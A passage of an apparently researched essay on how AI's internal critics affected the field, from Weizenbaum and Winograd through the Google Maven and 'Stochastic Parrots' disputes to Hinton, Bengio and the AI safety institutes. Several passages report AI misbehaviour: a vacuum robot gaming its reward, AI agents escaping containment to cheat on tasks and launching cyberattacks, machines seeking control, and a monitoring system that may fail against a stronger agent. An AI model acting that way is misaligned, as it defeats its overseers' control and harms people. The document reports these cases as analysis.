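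Professional groups are a second legacy. According to Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), Weizenbaum helped to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in the United States with Winograd, and a German counterpart, FIfF, with the computer scientist Christiane Floyd. CPSR grew out of discussions in 1981 among computer scientists in California who feared that unreliable software could start a nuclear war. It gave computer scientists who objected to military projects an organisation to belong to, and it named its annual prize after Wiener. The first winner was David Parnas, who had resigned from a panel on missile defence, and Weizenbaum won in 1988. CPSR dissolved in 2013, but FIfF still exists.

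The book found its most loyal readers in Germany. Sarasin (2022) follows its reception there, from a three-page article in the news magazine Der Spiegel in August 1978 to the fifteenth printing of the German translation in 2020. American scholars also noticed it, in journals of sociology, psychology and mathematics, but it did not gain the same lasting readership. Weizenbaum had advantages in Germany that he lacked in America. He had fled Berlin as a Jewish boy of 13, he could lecture and write in German, and in the 1980s a large peace movement was receptive to a computer scientist who attacked military research. *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* mentions two later German books in which he dwelt on the connection between computing and the military. He moved back to Berlin in 1996.

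The Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded centre in Berlin that studies the effects of digital technology on society, opened in 2017. It has its own staff and budget and has continued through two changes of chancellor. But the German government had decided to fund a national internet institute and held a competition to choose its hosts, so the institute would probably exist under another name without Weizenbaum. Its name and the revival of interest in ELIZA since ChatGPT show how much Germans respect him, but neither is evidence that he changed what AI researchers did.

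### Winograd's other line of work

Terry Winograd wrote the program SHRDLU for his doctorate at MIT between 1968 and 1970. It was far more capable than ELIZA. It took typed instructions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, boxes and pyramids. When told to pick up a big red block, it first cleared away whatever was on top. When told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it did not know which one the user meant. It could also explain why it had moved something. Unlike ELIZA, which only rearranged the user's words, SHRDLU kept a model of the table and used it to work out what a word such as "it" referred to.

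This worked because Winograd had described everything in that small world beforehand. Extending the method to ordinary conversation proved much harder than its admirers had hoped. After moving to Stanford in 1973, he spent several years developing new ways to represent knowledge in programs. He also talked regularly with Hubert Dreyfus and with John Searle, another Berkeley philosopher who doubted that programs could understand language. Winograd then met Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister who had spent three years in prison after the 1973 coup.

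In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Winograd and Flores argued that AI rested on a mistaken view of thought. A program works on a description of the world, so its designers must decide in advance what could matter. People, they argued, mostly act without one. Following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, they pointed out that a carpenter pays attention to a hammer only when something goes wrong with it. From Searle and other philosophers of language they took the idea that speaking is a way of making commitments, such as promises. A computer cannot make commitments, they argued, because nobody can hold it responsible. They concluded that researchers should stop trying to build machines that understand and should design tools that help people work together.

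Flores's company sold such a tool, the Coordinator, an early email program in which people marked their messages as requests, offers or promises so that everyone could see what was still outstanding. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman later objected that systems of this kind impose discipline on the people who use them. Her objection was a version of Weizenbaum's complaint about forcing human relations into a machine's categories, but it was aimed at an alternative that a critic of AI had proposed.

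Winograd had more success with human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. He built up Stanford's teaching in the subject and later helped to found the university's design institute. He gave researchers who shared his doubts a respectable reason to leave AI and somewhere to go. He did not start human-computer interaction, which had its own annual conference from the early 1980s and grew mainly because millions of people were buying personal computers. He also did not persuade AI researchers as a whole to change course. AI funding shrank again in the late 1980s mainly because expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, had disappointed their buyers.

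Winograd's diagnosis has held up less well than Weizenbaum's moral argument. Modern language models learn from enormous amounts of text, without a hand-written description of the world, and can converse on almost any subject. Winograd and Flores could still reply that a model which makes a promise bears no responsibility for keeping it, but that is a claim about commitment and no longer a prediction of what the machines will fail to do.

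### Why they had different effects

The three critics differed in several ways at once.

| | Wiener | Weizenbaum | Winograd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing among AI researchers | Eminent, but the field's founders avoided him | Known for ELIZA, which he himself called simple | Author of a program they admired |
| Timing | 1947–1960, as military funding was beginning | 1972–1976, while ARPA was demanding practical results | 1986, shortly before enthusiasm for expert systems collapsed |
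| Allies | Union leaders, who did not act | Mumford, later the German peace movement | Flores, Dreyfus and colleagues in computing |
| What researchers could do instead | Refuse requests; work for the unions | Leave certain research undone | Design tools for people to use |

Three cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Winograd had the best position in every row except perhaps eminence, so his standing with fellow researchers might explain his result as easily as the alternative he offered. A funding body had asked James Lighthill for his opinion, although he had never built an AI program, but none had asked Wiener, Weizenbaum or Winograd.

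There is still good reason to think that the alternative mattered. A graduate student whom Weizenbaum convinced in 1976 had to abandon a thesis on speech recognition and find another subject alone, while one whom Winograd convinced ten years later could keep writing programs, publish in a growing field and get a job in it. Near and Miceli's theory of whistleblowing holds that organisations resist most when they depend on the practice being reported, and it would predict this difference if it also applies to individual careers. Weizenbaum might have replied that the scientists who proposed the land mines had also offered an alternative.

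Winograd's approach was easier to follow partly because he asked nobody to stop. People who moved into human-computer interaction left AI to those who had no doubts about it, and they had no say over how their former colleagues used the results. One of Winograd's doctoral students, Larry Page, left Stanford to start Google, which later employed Geoffrey Hinton and became one of the largest developers of AI in the world.

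## Google employees who objected to present harms, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 thousands of Google employees raised much the same objection against their employer that Wiener had raised alone when he refused to help missile engineers. Two years later Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's research on AI ethics, clashed with the company over a paper on language models. Both disputes concerned technology that Google was already building or selling, so people could judge most of the objections without predicting how AI might develop.

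### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to label objects in drone video automatically. Google signed its contract in September 2017 and kept quiet about it until journalists found out in March 2018. By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to a New York Times report excerpted by CNAS, a Washington think tank. IT-Online (2018) printed the letter, which opened with the statement that Google "should not be in the business of war".

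About 4,000 people eventually signed, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. About a dozen resigned, Gizmodo (2018) reported. More than 90 academics backed the employees in an open letter, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. Lucy Suchman, the critic of Winograd and Flores's Coordinator, co-wrote the letter.

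Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the Pentagon drone contract was worth only $9 million. On 31 May The Intercept (2018) published internal emails in which Google's business development staff expected military drone work to bring in $15 million a year at first and $250 million eventually. The next day Greene told employees that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. On 7 June Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue.

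| | What staff demanded, April 2018 | What Google promised, June 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Cancel it | Finish the contract, seek no more | Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work |
| Weapons | Neither Google nor its contractors will ever build "warfare technology" | No AI whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No list of excluded uses |
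| Surveillance | No separate demand | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No list of excluded uses |
| Other military work | Not mentioned | Continues, for example in cybersecurity and training | Includes classified work for "any lawful government purpose" |

The protest very probably caused Google to let the contract lapse. Google staff had been planning to expand the business, and no other reason for dropping the contract has come to light. The principles are slightly harder to attribute to the protest, because Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google saw the need for them when it first considered the contract. Even if that is right, Google signed the contract and worked on it for nine months without publishing any principles, then published them two months after thousands of employees demanded a policy.

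The effect on the Pentagon was much smaller. In a 2019 email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, told staff that another company would take over the project and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. The protest changed who wrote the software but did not stop the military from getting it. Giving in also cost Google little, since even the hoped-for $250 million a year would have been about 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

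### What became of the pledge

The pledge constrained Google for a while. In October 2018 the company stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may have been an excuse. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In December 2022 Google won a share of the $9 billion contract that replaced the one it had passed up. The pledge was in force when Google signed both contracts, but it concerned technology whose main purpose was harmful, and a general-purpose service sold to an army could fall outside it.

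On 4 February 2025, two weeks after President Trump took office, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue (Bloomberg Law, *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles*, 2025). The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. In *Responsible AI*, Google explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in a global competition over it. The company still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and to check that benefits substantially outweigh risks.

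Google's military work then grew quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four AI suppliers (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In December it opened an AI portal for all its personnel, running on Google's Gemini models. On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified work (SpaceWar, 2026, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*). They argued that Google could not see how the military used its models on networks cut off from the internet. Google signed the classified deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

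Under the contract, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon, and that Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

The second protest failed partly because it was small. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and nearly 5% of them signed the Maven letter. By 2026 it had about 190,000, and the new letter eventually gathered roughly 1,000 signatures, or about 0.5%. But Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened staff throughout the industry. Some employees had not heard of the letter. The fall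 in participation may therefore reflect how hard it had become to organise as much as what employees thought.

Refusing had also become riskier. When Anthropic rejected similar terms earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Google faced no such threat in 2018. By 2026, Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted comparable terms.

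Several employees resigned, including Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Turner had written a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts. According to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Google never evaluated it. In Kingdon's terms, Turner had a proposal ready, but the policy window was already closing.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted her with researchers who had left for fear of what AI might do in future. Liguori spoke out despite a lifetime non-disparagement agreement. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, a Google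 executive told British staff in early November that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise it. Google gave way on the clause but kept the contracts, as the theory of whistleblowing predicts. It can still withdraw the assurance, as it withdrew the weapons pledge.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru and Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major. They asked whether language models could be too big, and put the case against ever larger ones in several steps:

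- **Cost.** Training uses a great deal of electricity, and the people most exposed to climate change are among the least likely to benefit from the models.
- **Data.** A larger collection of internet text is not necessarily more diverse, because young men and people in rich countries write a disproportionate share of it. Filters meant to remove pornography can also remove discussions among gay and transgender people. Nobody can properly document a collection that large.
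- **Meaning.** A model strings together word sequences according to how often they go together, without reference to what they mean. The paper's title comes from this claim. Readers supply the meaning themselves, as ELIZA's users did, so the same fluency makes it cheap to produce convincing falsehoods.

They recommended weighing these costs before building a model and budgeting to select and document its data, but they did not ask for a ban.

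The paper's most striking figure was an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. In 2021 a team led by the Google engineer David Patterson recalculated the emissions and found the estimate about 88 times too high. The broader concern about environmental harm persisted despite the error, as the later turn in American opinion against data centres suggests. The warning about convincing falsehoods has also held up. The description of models as parrots has held up least well, because later models solve difficult problems whose answers do not appear in their training text.

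Google asked Gebru in November 2020 to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Both sides agree that she set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would otherwise work out a leaving date. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had submitted the paper a day before its deadline instead of allowing two weeks for review, and that it ignored relevant work on efficiency and on reducing bias. He also said Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned. Google had ended her employment immediately, while she was on holiday, citing a critical message she had sent to an internal group for women.

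Patterson's correction suggests that Dean had a point about efficiency, but Gebru's account of her departure is stronger. Her email offered at most to negotiate a departure date, and Google chose the date without her. Pichai later apologised for the distress the episode caused but did not say Google was wrong to end her employment.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about the treatment of Gebru. Both statements could be true, since she had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

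### What followed

Researchers have cited the paper thousands of times, and the phrase "stochastic parrot" came into use in general journalism. The dismissals must explain part of this attention, because few conference papers get front-page coverage before publication. Nobody can now tell how many people read the paper because of the scandal.

The two women's most practical legacy predates the dispute. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, a standard form recording where data came from and what it is suitable for. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe what a model can do and for whom it works badly. After leaving Google, Mitchell joined Hugging Face, whose website researchers use to share models, routinely with model cards. Google also publishes model cards for Gemini. The departures may have sped up the spread of both ideas, but cannot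 have started it.

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including MacArthur and Ford. That is too little to train a leading model. The institute has its own staff and budget but depends on grants to survive.

The clearest trace in law is the word "datasheets". The European Union's AI Act (2024) lists datasheets on training data among the documents that makers of high-risk systems will have to keep. The term was already in the European Commission's first draft of April 2021, only four months after Gebru left Google, so her 2018 proposal is a likelier source than her dismissal. Even that is uncertain, because engineers had used datasheets for electronic components for decades. Several members of the US Congress wrote to Pichai about Gebru in December 2020, but no federal law followed.

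### Who gets a hearing

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle", Korn reported. Asked in the same interview about Gebru and other critics whom Google had pushed out, he said their concerns were different from his and "aren't as existentially serious". He added that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving.

Mitchell replied that Hinton could have used the moment to say that dismissing Gebru was wrong. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the Maven protest, called his departure a "redemption tour" by someone who had not supported colleagues when they took real risks much earlier in their careers. She also objected to his use of "existential", saying that AI already endangered some people's lives and livelihoods. Hinton later told Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention, though he still thought displacement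 by more intelligent machines was the more serious threat.

Maria Farrell had made a complaint similar to Whittaker's in her essay *The Prodigal Techbro*, which The Conversationalist published in 2020, nine months before Gebru left Google. Farrell, a writer with long experience in digital rights, took her title from the parable of the son who squanders his inheritance and is welcomed home with a feast, while the brother who stayed and worked gets nothing. She argued that technology executives who repent receive book deals, funding and moral authority, while the activists who were right all along stay poor and unheard. One of her examples is Ross Lajeunesse, who lobbied for Google for years before deciding that the company had changed. Farrell thought it had only begun to treat some insiders the way it had always treated outsiders.

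The theory of biased advice answers only part of Farrell's argument. It explains why a convert gets attention, since activists were expected to criticise Google and Lajeunesse was not, but not why a convert should then lead the work of finding remedies, which takes knowledge that activists have spent years acquiring. Farrell also argues that if people can earn a salary from a harmful product and then a second reputation from denouncing it, they have less reason to refuse the job. Her evidence is a handful of cases and a search through her own contacts, and she does not count who gets the money and invitations.

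Her essay compares insiders with outsiders, however, and mentions the exclusion of women and people of colour only in an aside. Gebru was an insider, and a Black woman. Critics of Hinton's reception point out that a white man who left on good terms was celebrated for a warning, while she had lost her job over one. The difficulty is that Hinton and Gebru differed in nearly everything else as well:

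- **Seniority.** Hinton was 75 and had a Turing Award. This explains a good deal, but seniority is not independent of race and gender if women and Black researchers have had fewer chances to acquire it.
- **Timing and the kind of harm.** ChatGPT appeared between the two departures, so by 2023 millions of people had used a language model. Extinction also makes a better headline than biased training data. When Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer with no special eminence, claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient, he got worldwide coverage, although hardly any experts believed him.
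- **Manner of exit.** Hinton said he had not left in order to criticise Google, as KERO's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'* reported. Google publicly disputed Gebru's conduct and Mitchell's, which gave anybody inclined to ignore them a reason.
- **Money.** Google already used language models in its search engine, the source of most of its revenue, and Gebru's paper questioned the race to enlarge them. Hinton's warning came with no demand that Google in particular had to meet.

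In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, also a Black woman, showed that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, against 0.8% at most for lighter-skinned men. IBM and Microsoft soon released more accurate versions. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police. Companies did respond to Black women when the product brought in little money and public pressure was intense. This gives some support to the revenue explanation but doesn't rule out discrimination, which could work by demanding more proof from some critics than from others. Buolamwini and Gebru had measured error rates that the companies could reproduce, whereas Hinton in 2023 offered mainly his judgement.

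## Hinton, Bengio and Russell: from warnings to international bodies

Eight years before Hinton left Google, Stuart Russell persuaded leaders of AI research to sign a statement about its risks. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter. Russell headed its list of prominent signatories. The *AI Open Letter* described research on making AI robust and beneficial as "both important and timely". It did not ask anyone to stop their work, so the founders of DeepMind could sign alongside people who feared for human survival.

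A companion paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), described the research they wanted in more detail. It explained why even a mathematically proven system can go wrong. The proof shows that the system will meet its requirements if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold, but the assumptions may be false or the requirements badly chosen. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. Wiener had made this point with his bottle factory in 1960, but Russell and his colleagues turned it into topics that a university department could work on.

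Elon Musk gave $10 million within days of the open letter. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) attributes the gift to his seeing so many leading researchers agree. Only the early signatures could have influenced him, however. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (CSER, 2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, counted just over 70 scientists as signatories on 11 January, and CSER (2015) announced the gift on 15 January. Thousands more people signed later. Musk was also among the first signatories, had attended the conference and had been warning about AI since 2014. The letter may therefore have influenced where the money went more than whether he gave it, by showing him that respectable academics would accept it.

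Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants worth about $7 million in total. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, supplied $1,186,000 of this after deciding that Musk's money could not cover all the good proposals. Its staff described the programme as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI risk. They thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere, but far from clear that most would. The winners included Russell and Paul Christiano, who in 2024 became head of AI safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute. Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, helped to review the applications. Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning, the method using many-layered neural networks that would lead to ChatGPT, was somewhat under-represented among the projects.

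### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

The 2015 grants helped create a small research field, but no government set up a body to test AI for catastrophic risks until 2023. Hinton told the New York Times on 1 May of that year that he had left Google and that part of him regretted his life's work. He had expected machines to overtake human intelligence in 30 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 5 to 20.

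Hinton based his warnings partly on a comparison of brains and computers. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and the largest language models of the time had perhaps a trillion, yet they held far more general knowledge than any person. He inferred that their method of learning might be better than the brain's. Computers can also share what they learn, because thousands of identical copies of a model can each train on different text and then average the changes to their connections. This transfers up to a trillion numbers at a time, while a spoken sentence carries perhaps 100 bits. He also argued that a machine able to pursue goals would discover that gaining control helps with almost any of them, and that there are few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

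The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983, when neural networks were outside the mainstream. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) remembers him as an enthusiastic advocate and doubts that even Hinton saw then where his approach would lead.

In *Bengio* (2026), an open letter to employees of frontier AI companies, Bengio wrote that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning. He had told himself that the risks, if real, were remote and that somebody else would solve them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he could no longer believe this. In March 2023, he and Russell signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Bengio had already helped write a 2018 declaration on responsible AI in Montreal,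 but his change of mind was about the risk of humans losing control of AI.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included Russell and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it, and it did not commit the executives to any action.

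Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July. Russell proposed specific rules, including a requirement to shut down any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. Congress enacted no such rules in the next two years. Hinton told the BBC in 2024 that Downing Street had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income, which the government did not adopt. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all backed California's safety bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

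### Ten weeks in Britain

The quickest government response came from Britain. Its sequence shows which steps Hinton could have influenced.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much more capable model |
| 22 March | Bengio, Russell and others call for a pause |
| 29 March | A government white paper proposes leaving AI to existing regulators |
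| 24 April | The government announces £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models |
| 1 May | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; the official account mentions "existential threats" |
| 30 May | The one-sentence extinction statement appears |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
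| 1–2 November | 28 countries and the European Union sign a declaration at Bletchley Park; Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute |

The government announced the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute a week before Hinton resigned, so his resignation cannot have caused it. In April ministers had presented the taskforce partly as a way for Britain to build its own AI, but by November its main job was to test other people's models for dangers. In June Sunak had appointed Ian Hogarth as its chairman. Hogarth was an investor who had published an essay in April, also before Hinton's resignation, calling for a slower race towards powerful AI.

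Hinton more plausibly influenced the summit. Between 29 March and 7 June, the government went from planning no new regulator to calling other governments together about catastrophic risk. But the heads of three AI companies also warned Sunak in person during those ten weeks, and he was looking for an international role for Britain after Brexit. Without the government's internal papers, nobody can say which of these persuaded him.

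ChatGPT makes it even harder to tell what effect the warnings had, because it prompted both the warnings and governments' interest in AI. Bengio dates his change of mind to its release. Even if ChatGPT alone had caused the summit, the warnings would still have come first and would look like the cause.

Russell's 2015 letter offers a rough comparison. Its signatories were also eminent and had a similar worry, but they got a research programme from a billionaire and nothing from governments. This suggests that warnings by pioneers were not enough without a product that ministers could try. The warnings of 2023 could still have had an effect, most plausibly on the choice of subject. A government alarmed by ChatGPT could have set up a body on jobs, copyright or misinformation, but the British one studied weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which matched what Hinton, Bengio and the company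 executives had been saying.

### Places filled and places created

Bengio now has a role in many bodies, but in most cases he took a place that a government would have offered to someone else if he had declined. For example, he joined the advisory board of the British taskforce in September 2023, five months after the government announced it.

The International AI Safety Report follows the same pattern. At Bletchley, governments agreed to support an assessment of the scientific evidence on advanced AI, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. The project resembled the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and France and Canada had proposed a similar panel for AI in 2018. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* dates the first full edition to January 2025 and an update to that October. The team said AI was advancing too fast for an annual report. The second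 edition came out in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio told a panel that month that he had seen a rapid rise in autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

Without Bengio, Britain would probably have commissioned the report from someone else, but the choice of chair still mattered. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026) calls Bengio the most cited scientist alive, and governments that suspected Britain of exaggerating could hardly question his competence. A chair with LeCun's views might have given loss of control less space. But the report had many contributors, which limited how much any chair could shape it, and it sets out their disagreements.

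The United Nations (UN) gave Bengio a similar position. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on the recommendation of an earlier advisory body. A UN briefing introduced Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as the panel's co-chairs. They presented a preliminary report before governments met in Geneva in July 2026. Chairing the first international report must have made Bengio an obvious candidate to co-chair the panel, so his influence here may come from his earlier appointments as much as from his warnings.

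The EU's AI Act, which was already law, required a code of practice spelling out what makers of general-purpose models must do. In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office appointed Bengio to chair the working group on technical ways to reduce the most serious risks. The final code, published in July 2025, asks companies to assess their most capable models for risks including loss of control. The Act already mentioned problems of control, so Bengio did not introduce the subject, but he may have affected what companies have to do about it. Comparing the code's successive drafts with his group's proposals would show how much.

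Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, in June 2025 out of Mila, the AI institute he had founded in Montreal. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), it began with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero is building what it calls Scientist AI, a system intended to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Before an AI agent acts, Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software could block the action if that probability was too high. This works only if the estimate is honest and accurate, and nobody has yet shown that it would remain so when the agent is more capable than the system checking it.

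In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero much more money, up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that it will pay for an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada. The announcement came within ten days of Coxon's resignation post, but the post is unlikely to have caused it, because two governments can hardly have agreed on a joint package that quickly. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave a national motive as well as a safety one, saying that the investment strengthened the country's "sovereign AI capacity". Without Bengio, Canada might have spent the money on another domestic laboratory, but that laboratory would not have done this kind of research.

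### Two renamed institutes

The American government announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit. The British and American institutes have both since been through a change of government, so they are the best available test of whether the new bodies last.

| Body | What it rests on | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | A ministerial decision | Still testing leading models, as the AI Security Institute |
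| American institute | An executive decision | Renamed in 2025, with a different mandate |
| AI summits | Invitations from a host country | No longer have "safety" in the title |
| International AI Safety Report | An agreement between governments, with British support | Two editions and interim updates |
| EU code of practice | The AI Act | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties |
| UN scientific panel | A General Assembly resolution | Too new to judge |
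| LawZero | Donations and government grants | Too new to judge |

Britain's Labour government, which replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Its researchers continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for research on making AI systems act as their makers intend. The new mandate dropped more of the AI ethics community's concerns than of the AI safety community's. The institute has its own staff and budget and has outlived the government that created it, so it meets the test for a lasting institution, although a minister could still close it.

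The American case is less clear. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked the order that had guided federal work on AI safety under Joe Biden. In June the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept testing models for threats to national security, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and also became responsible for guarding against what the administration saw as burdensome foreign regulation. The office and some of its expertise therefore survived a change of president, but it lost much of its original purpose, which no statute had protected.

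The summits changed more gradually. Seoul hosted the second in 2024, and Paris held an "Action" summit in 2025, where Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. New Delhi held an "Impact" summit in 2026. Governments now use these meetings largely to promote investment, and the summits have no staff who could resist this. The scientific report outlasted the agenda of the meeting that commissioned it, probably because it had its own chair, secretariat and publication schedule.

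### Why people believed Hinton

Hinton's prizes made it easy for reporters to explain why he mattered. By 2023 he had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and was known as the "Godfather of AI". He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, after Bletchley, so it could explain his later invitations but not the response to his departure.

Hinton was 75 and did not need the job, as Google had bought his small company for $44 million in 2013. His resignation was therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's, since someone who only half believed the warning could also have afforded to retire. But his age also made him more credible, because he was not starting a competing company or building a career, and it was hard to see what he stood to gain.

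Hinton's resignation also gave the press an event to report on a particular day. Bengio had no company to leave, and his signature on the pause letter five weeks earlier attracted less notice. Russell had published similar warnings for years, so another told people little. Hinton had promoted neural networks for half a century, and according to the theory of biased advice, listeners should take most notice when a longtime advocate changes sides.

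The experiment with Mark Lynas, who changed sides on GM crops, is a reason for some caution about this explanation, because viewers hardly trusted him more for having done so. A change of sides may mainly influence journalists, who need something new to report, and reach the public through the extra coverage. Hinton's regret was also easier to put in a headline than his argument that copies of a model can share what they learn.

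### LeCun and the limits of a pioneer's authority

Yann LeCun, who shared Hinton and Bengio's Turing Award, has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence preposterous, and he did not sign the extinction statement. Since LeCun has also won major prizes, Hinton's prizes alone are not enough reason to believe him over LeCun.

LeCun disputes parts of Hinton's argument. He says that people wish to dominate because they evolved as social animals, not because they are intelligent, and that machines will have whatever goals their designers give them. He also thinks that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that real intelligence needs, so fears based on them are premature. He expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by improving one design after another. Wright adds that LeCun believes researchers understand their models well enough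 to avoid large, dark surprises.

The last claim is the weakest. Wright points out that several important abilities, including writing computer code, first appeared as undesigned by-products of training. The progress of systems built on language models has weakened LeCun's second argument too. His point about domination is stronger, but Hinton's argument does not require machines to want power for its own sake. In his September 2026 speech to the UN Security Council, Bengio described AI agents that escaped their containment to cheat on their assigned tasks and launched cyberattacks along the way (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). They were pursuing ordinary goals. LeCun could answer that engineers found these faults and can now correct them, as they did with jet engines. The main question is whether the first uncontrolled failure of a much more capable system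 would leave time to correct it.

LeCun also has an interest in reassuring people about AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made most of these arguments, and he now has his own AI company. He has accused the executives who warn of extinction of seeking rules that would shut out competitors, a charge that does not fit Hinton or Bengio.

Hinton has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%, though he admits that the figure is a gut feeling. LeCun has put it below 0.01%. Both men understand neural networks as well as anybody alive, so that knowledge cannot explain either number. The difference must come from their beliefs about how machines will acquire goals, how companies and governments will react, and how much warning there will be. Only the first of these subjects is close to a pioneer's own work.

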